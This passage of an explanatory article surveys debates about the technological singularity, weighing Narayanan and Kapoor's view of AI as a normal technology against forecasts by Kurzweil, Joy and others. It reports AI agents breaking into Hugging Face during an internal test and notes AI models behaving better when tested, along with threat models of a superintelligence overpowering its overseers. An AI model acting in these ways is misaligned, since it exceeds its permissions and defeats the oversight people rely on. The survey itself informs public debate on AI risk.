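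The seaweed's later history supports them only in part. In California, divers covered the patches with tarpaulins and pumped chlorine underneath, and officials declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006. In the Mediterranean, the colony covered about a square metre when a biologist noticed it in 1984. Nobody removed it, and it spread over thousands of hectares. People can change a replicator's surroundings much more easily while it occupies a small area.

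Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerated threats lead to harmful responses. Britain used Malthus's forecast to justify its repressive nineteenth-century Poor Laws, and they feared that talk of extinction would make civil liberties look like a luxury. Joy's plan for worldwide inspections shows they had reason to worry. The harm done by overreacting is a reason to prefer precautions that do little damage if a threat turns out to be exaggerated, but it is not evidence that the threat is small. Brown and Duguid themselves wanted "radically new institutions", and hoped that Joy's warning would prove false because people had acted on it.

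### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this argument its best-known modern form in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades. They separate stages that people often lump together as AI progress:

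- *Invention* is the development of a new method, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* is turning the method into products and applications.
- *Adoption* is a person's or company's decision to use a product. As more of them do so, the technology spreads through society, which can require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

Faster invention does not automatically speed up the other stages. Electric power added little to factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station. To benefit from it, owners had to redesign whole factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

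Mistakes also slow adoption. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also protects people from machines with the wrong goals, because nobody gives a system important decisions until it has done well on less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. This should catch most crude errors, but it works less well for an AI model that can tell when someone is testing it and behave better during the test. Narayanan and Kapoor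 regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects more generally to treating technology as autonomous. He argues in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that people create technology at every stage, including the millions whose data feed it, and that a society which forgets this will deny them credit and pay. Nobody is responsible for a force of nature, so talk of an unstoppable singularity can also excuse the people in charge, such as the OpenAI staff who chose to launch tens of thousands of hacking agents with reduced safeguards. But people can be responsible for every part of a process that none of them can stop alone, as drivers are in a traffic jam.

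### How far adoption has got

In December 2026, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures on the share of American business establishments that use AI. The share had risen 0.4 percentage points to 25 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Fortune (2026) had put it below 20 percent in March. The share exceeds 60 percent in computing and publishing, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs ocenił, że zatrudnienie przy centrach danych przekroczyło trend*.

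Many people who use AI do so only occasionally. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In March 2026, Fortune reported that only 10 percent of management teams in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had quantified AI's effect on specific tasks, and only 1 percent had quantified its effect on earnings.

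These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. By late 2026, AI could do many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, yet few large companies could say what it added to their earnings. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take decades. But the earnings figures may not predict later gains, because the gains from electrification were small for a long time and then became very large.

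### What happened when Waymo's cars misbehaved

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of how society can correct a dangerous technology. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously, while its rival Cruise was more aggressive and had a worse safety record. Cruise lost its licence, fell behind and was due to shut down in 2025.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

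The ban applied to Waymo despite its good safety record. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had ranked it first for safety among the four self-driving companies they compared.

The restriction worked because the failure was easy to see, one company was clearly responsible, and the state could ban freeway driving without banning the cars altogether. Regulators can also make several attempts when each failure affects only a few cars on one stretch of road. The first pause of the year had not solved the problem, and by 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

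### Attackers do not have to wait

Slow adoption gives little protection against people who want to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). A criminal can start using an AI model the day it comes out, without retraining staff or getting approval from a safety committee.

Slow adoption can even help attackers, because organisations are slow to adopt defences too. Suppose criminals get a new hacking tool that works on all of a country's 1,000 hospitals, and each month a tenth of the unprotected hospitals install a defence. After two months, 810 hospitals are still exposed, and after a year, 282 still are.

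Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting AI models because freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time and would have to keep getting stricter.

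They also admit that governments have done little of this work. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to cooperate, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. This weakens their argument that institutions will adapt, since by their own account institutions are not adapting well. A few months' delay could also help if defenders used the time. In the hospital example, delaying the tool by six months while hospitals installed the defence would reduce the number exposed when the tool is released from 1,000 to 531.

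### AI that never leaves the laboratory

Recursive self-improvement does not need public adoption. A company can use its own AI to build better AI without persuading hospitals, redesigning factories or waiting for a regulator, and its staff are among the keenest users of AI. The low share of American businesses using AI is therefore almost no guide to how fast this loop can run. When METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, only about a quarter of American businesses used AI.

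In the September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, people using a better model still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) presents the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

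Their reply is persuasive about jobs but less so about safety, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only taking part in an internal test. If the test counts as deployment because the agents could reach the internet, then deployment includes what companies do in private, where customers, courts and regulators have the least influence. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. An army can adopt a system without public consent, much as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

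### A billion users

AI as Normal Technology argues that adoption is slow even though more than a billion people already use AI, because having access to a tool is different from changing how one works. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

That distinction matters for the benefits of AI, but a tool can harm people who have barely learned to use it. When a company updates a popular chatbot, hundreds of millions of people may be talking to the new version within days. A fault that seriously harmed one in 100,000 of a billion users would harm 10,000 people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some harmful effects of overly flattering chatbots, including what people call "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. A company can withdraw a chatbot as quickly as it released it, which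 is faster than recalling cars, but only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the update.

### Learning requires survivors

The institutions that Brown and Duguid admired mostly came after the damage. The United States set up its nuclear agencies after Hiroshima. Steamboats, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the industries that regulation made safer, exploded for decades before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852.

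Much therefore depends on whether smaller failures of the same kind come before a catastrophic one. The Hugging Face break-in is encouraging because it did limited damage, and within three months six companies had promised in the White House Accord to prevent such intrusions. Brown and Duguid would recognise this as society responding to a threat. But people can learn from a minor incident only what present systems can do. If a later system could overpower its overseers, people might not get a chance to recover from the first such failure and prevent another.

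The table applies these tests to several dangers.

| Danger | Does it need wide adoption? | Could people recover from the first failure? | What adaptation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe products, such as a faulty driverless car | Yes | Yes | Contain most of the harm |
| Sudden mass unemployment | Yes | Yes, with public support | Probably spread it over many years |
| AI-assisted hacking | No | Almost certainly | Limit the damage if defenders prepare early |
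| An engineered plague or mirror bacterium | No | Perhaps not | Help only if the defences are ready beforehand |
| A dangerous superintelligence built in secret | No | Perhaps not | Very little once it exists |
| Gradual dependence on machines | Yes | Unclear, because no single failure marks it | Slow it down, if people are willing to refuse |

Gradual dependence is the hardest of these to judge. Slow adoption gives people more time to object, but adoption also creates the dependence. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A machine could pass every test a cautious employer sets, earn more responsibility each year and never cause an accident. Customers, managers and regulators would all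 have good reasons to be satisfied, so the usual checks would not stop people from becoming dependent on it.

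## How well have the forecasts held up?

People have been forecasting superhuman machines since the 1960s, and sceptics have argued for about as long that such machines are far off. Many of these forecasts have now reached their target dates. The reassuring ones come from Brown and Duguid, a poll of robotics researchers at the MIT conference "Humanoids 2000", and a 2021 article by Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies technology trends. The table gives the state of each forecast in December 2026.

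| Forecast | Date given | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Undecided |
| Joy (2000): the breakthrough to molecular assemblers | By about 2020 | Wrong |
| Joy (2000): computers a million times as powerful as a PC | By 2030 | Right, and early |
| Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029 and 2045 | Undecided |
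| Brown and Duguid (2001): machines far from a five-year-old's language and common sense | None | Right for about 20 years, now wrong about language |
| "Humanoids 2000": no possibility that robots will displace people | None | Impossible to score yet |
| Modis (2021): no sign of the milestones that exponential change requires | 2001 to 2021 | Disputed |

### Dates that passed

Like Good, Moravec set his date too early. In 1988 he expected supercomputers with human-level intelligence by 2010, and ten years later he moved the date to 2040. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI in 2012 and found that more than a third predicted it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon. Forecasts that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. A date that rests only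 on its author's expertise therefore deserves little weight.

Joy was badly wrong about nanotechnology. He expected electronics made from single molecules to become enormously lucrative by 2010 and the breakthrough to assemblers to come by about 2020, but neither happened. His forecast for computers came true early, without the molecular electronics he thought they needed to keep improving. He predicted that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which did roughly a billion calculations a second. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, which uses ordinary silicon circuits, does about a million billion a second, though these calculations are less precise.

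Reassurances about the limits of AI held up at first but have become less accurate. In 2001 Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was "still almost as far as it ever was" from a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. That was a fair description then and for most of the next two decades. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a human and with the language model GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a character. The judges picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time.

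Brown and Duguid also thought robots' greatest handicap was their lack of a social existence. They expected artificial life to remain a metaphor for society at least until machines could do things like enter a debate, survive a committee meeting or reach an agreement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face argued over plans, vetoed one and divided up the work.

Brown and Duguid's general remark about forecasting has held up better. They observed that people have rarely predicted explosive growth like that of the World Wide Web, and that the explosive growth they do predict often fails to come. Language machines have since grown explosively, which Brown and Duguid did not expect, while the assemblers Joy predicted have not arrived.

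Researchers in the "Humanoids 2000" poll collectively rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale of zero to five. The question set no date, so their answer can't miss a deadline as Good's forecast did, and a simple count of failed forecasts makes the warnings look worse than the reassurances. The answer was also far more confident than anyone's knowledge in 2000 could justify, since "eventually" includes every future century.

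### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on a theory he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up at least exponentially. He thinks most long-range forecasts are too cautious because people intuitively assume the present pace will continue.

In 2000 he estimated that the rate of *paradigm shifts*, in which a fundamentally new method replaces an old one, was doubling about every ten years. From this he concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The figure follows if each decade runs throughout at the speed it reaches by its end:

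10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years, with three quarters of that after 2080. By the same reasoning, 2000 to 2026 should have brought roughly 73 years' worth of progress, but nobody can check this because progress in general has no unit.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil tried to measure the pace of change with a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows the wait until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the waits shrink towards zero as the milestones approach the present.

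Critics, including the biologist P. Z. Myers, objected that Kurzweil had chosen events that fit. Even if he had chosen honestly, the chart could show a straight line just because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If a chronicler with this bias lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the waits between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on such a chart. Someone in 1300 could have drawn the same line and concluded that history was about to reach its climax.

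Kurzweil replied that he had combined 15 lists by other people and institutions, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and that they all showed the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked the events himself, but it does not solve the chronicler problem, because the compilers were all looking back from roughly the same date.

Modis, who had collected some of the data that Kurzweil used, reached the opposite conclusion. In 2021 he argued that the exponential trend required about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, each as important as the Internet, the transistor, nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure, and he found none. But his count also depends on who chooses the milestones, and recent ones are hard to recognise. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, the New York Times gave it a few paragraphs in a column of radio news. Modis's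 twenty years included CRISPR gene editing and the neural-network methods behind today's language models, which most people first encountered through ChatGPT in 2022.

### Exponentials that level off

Kurzweil has better evidence in computing, where engineers can measure how many calculations a dollar buys. The main objection is that growth that looks exponential may be the start of an S-curve, which rises ever faster at first and then flattens as it nears a limit. If two quantities both start at 1 and double in the first year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000, their growth will look nearly the same for the first few years.

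| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After five years, hardly any measurement could distinguish them. In 2006 The Economist extrapolated the number of blades on a razor to infinity to mock people who ignore this.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that when one levels off, another takes over, as vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so many S-curves can still add up to exponential growth. The past twenty years fit this fairly well. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, and designers turned to chips that do many calculations at once, which happened to suit neural networks. But a replacement doesn't always arrive. Airliners got faster for half a century but have hardly sped up since the 1960s, because flying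 above the speed of sound cost more than most passengers would pay. The law of accelerating returns therefore describes past progress in computing better than it explains why that progress must continue.

Kurzweil's wider record depends on who grades it. He reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86 percent as correct or nearly so. When Armstrong asked volunteers to grade his predictions for 2019, they judged more than half of them false. The two sets cover different years, so the grades don't directly contradict each other, but Kurzweil had many chances to be generous when grading his own predictions.

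### A proof that nobody fully understands

Vinge's forecast window runs until 2030, and mathematical results from 2026 have made his forecast look much better than it did a few years ago. In September, OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. Apart from the negative even integers, all of these points lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. This means that the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers about as evenly as they could be.

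Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the claimed proof. Alpöge started from the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier field. That method relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet expert in the parts it had worked out.

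The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof and the statement of the theorem were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several checking programs, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

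Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the result is superhuman in this field by any ordinary standard. It goes well beyond the computer victories at chess, because a researcher has to invent methods rather than choose among legal moves. But Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, and a person still chose this problem and steered Claude towards a promising approach. The collaboration is closer to Vinge's idea of people and computers working as a superhuman team, in which the human share is shrinking.

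The proof also bears on Vinge's event horizon. He would expect a mind beyond ours to produce true arguments that no person can follow. Yet people established within a day that this proof was correct, without having to either understand the machine or simply trust it.

### Has the singularity begun?

During 2026, the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had arrived or was close. They meant different things by it.

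| Speaker | Statement | Meaning | Nearest of the three older meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (May) | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | The present era, leading up to AGI | None clearly |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (July) | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Gradual but ever faster change | Accelerating change |
| Elon Musk, xAI (January and July) | "We are in the Singularity" | A point of no return as AI passes human intelligence | Event horizon |
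| Jack Clark, Anthropic (October) | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science, which improves AI | Intelligence explosion, in a mild form |

Altman had explained what he meant a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The essay opens by placing humanity past the event horizon, but then describes the 2030s in some detail, including people who still love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge's event horizon would make such a description impossible. Altman also forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, and the year's results in mathematics have confirmed this.

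Musk ran into the same difficulty. In January he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", yet in the same interview he forecast extraordinary abundance beyond it (LaPresse, 2026). His dates also have a poor record. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when that failed he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

Hassabis was more tentative. He told Semafor that to him the word "means the era that we're in", though being in the foothills would mean that the singularity has not yet arrived. In a later talk at Stanford, he said he thought people would realise ten years from now that they had been standing in the foothills. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he also expects that AGI could arrive within four years or even sooner, which is close to Kurzweil's forecast of 2029.

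Clark gave the most testable version. In a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank, he described a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and better technology supports more capable AI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US GDP grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That would require growth of more than 9 percent a year for four years, far above the usual pace, so by 2030 it will be clear whether anything like it happened.

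News reports can add a meaning the speaker did not intend. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) carries a Reuters account of Clark's lecture that describes a singularity as AI development outpacing human control. But according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*, Clark thought people still had control of AI and a few years left to set up safeguards.

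Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, disputed the announcements with a stricter definition. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The agents at Hugging Face were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

The announcements are reasonable if "singularity" means accelerating change, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed supports them. They are premature in Vinge's sense, because people are still in charge. The speakers also had a financial interest in making them, since Musk spoke as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round and Clark spoke a month before Anthropic's shares went on the market.

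### Is it an apocalyptic myth?

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Altman as saying of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." Some scholars have long seen religious themes in such remarks. The philosopher John Gray argued in *On the Road to Immortality* (2011) that the singularity echoes apocalyptic myths, in which a world-transforming event is about to interrupt history. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, developed this comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, believers feel alienated from a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to entering it in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, with uploaded minds in place of purified bodies. He also thought such promises helped researchers win prestige and funding.

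The resemblance to religion is real and extends to the pessimists. Joy's warning that humanity was "on the cusp of the further perfection of extreme evil" could have come from a sermon.

Where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle rejected the idea, partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In the 1960s, radio astronomers detected radiation left over from the hot early universe, and this evidence favoured Lemaître's idea.

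The criticism does support a narrower point. If some people would expect an imminent transformation whatever the evidence, neither the strength of their conviction nor the number of people who share it is evidence that it will happen. Their predicted dates are especially suspect when they fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. The argument has to rest on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's hopes, such as a computer-checked proof. The same caution applies to people who find it comforting to believe that nothing fundamental will change.

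### How likely is a catastrophe?

In his 2000 essay, Joy cited two estimates of humanity's chances of survival. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy gave no time span for either estimate. Leslie's book, *The End of the World* (1996), considers the next five centuries and all causes of extinction.

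Recent estimates are mostly about AI alone. Common Dreams reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In a December 2024 BBC interview, he gave a timeframe of thirty years. Anthropic's Hubinger thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade is above 10 percent. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future quotes this figure, but its author thinks the chance is lower.

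In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts on various dangers. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but the two groups' forecasts remained far apart.

| Who | What would happen | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Human extinction from any cause | Five centuries | At least 30% |
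| Kurzweil | Humanity fails to "make it through" | Not stated | Less than 50% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Superforecasters (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2022 to 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts on the panel (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2022 to 2100 | 3% |

An average of these numbers would have no clear meaning. Some cover every cause of extinction, while others cover only AI. Kurzweil's phrase could include disasters that leave survivors. Several are limits rather than best guesses, since "at least 30 percent" is compatible with 90 percent.

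The length of the forecast period matters just as much. If the risk is the same every year, Leslie's 30 percent over five centuries is about 0.07 percent a year, while Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, roughly fifteen times as high. Hubinger's annual figure is also more than 200 times the superforecasters'. The conversion is doubtful, though, because most of these forecasters do not expect a steady risk. Someone who thinks the danger lies in a brief transition to superintelligence would put nearly all of the risk into a few years.

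The estimates also depend on what people do next, and few forecasters state their assumptions about this. A warning that frightens governments into acting may prevent the disaster it predicts and then look mistaken. Waiting to see whether extinction happens also cannot show that a forecaster underestimated its chance, because nobody would be left to record the error.

The institute instead checked the panels' short-range forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more so. But individuals whose short-range forecasts were more accurate did not hold noticeably different views of the long-run danger, so the check gives no reason to trust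 one group's estimate of extinction risk over the other's.
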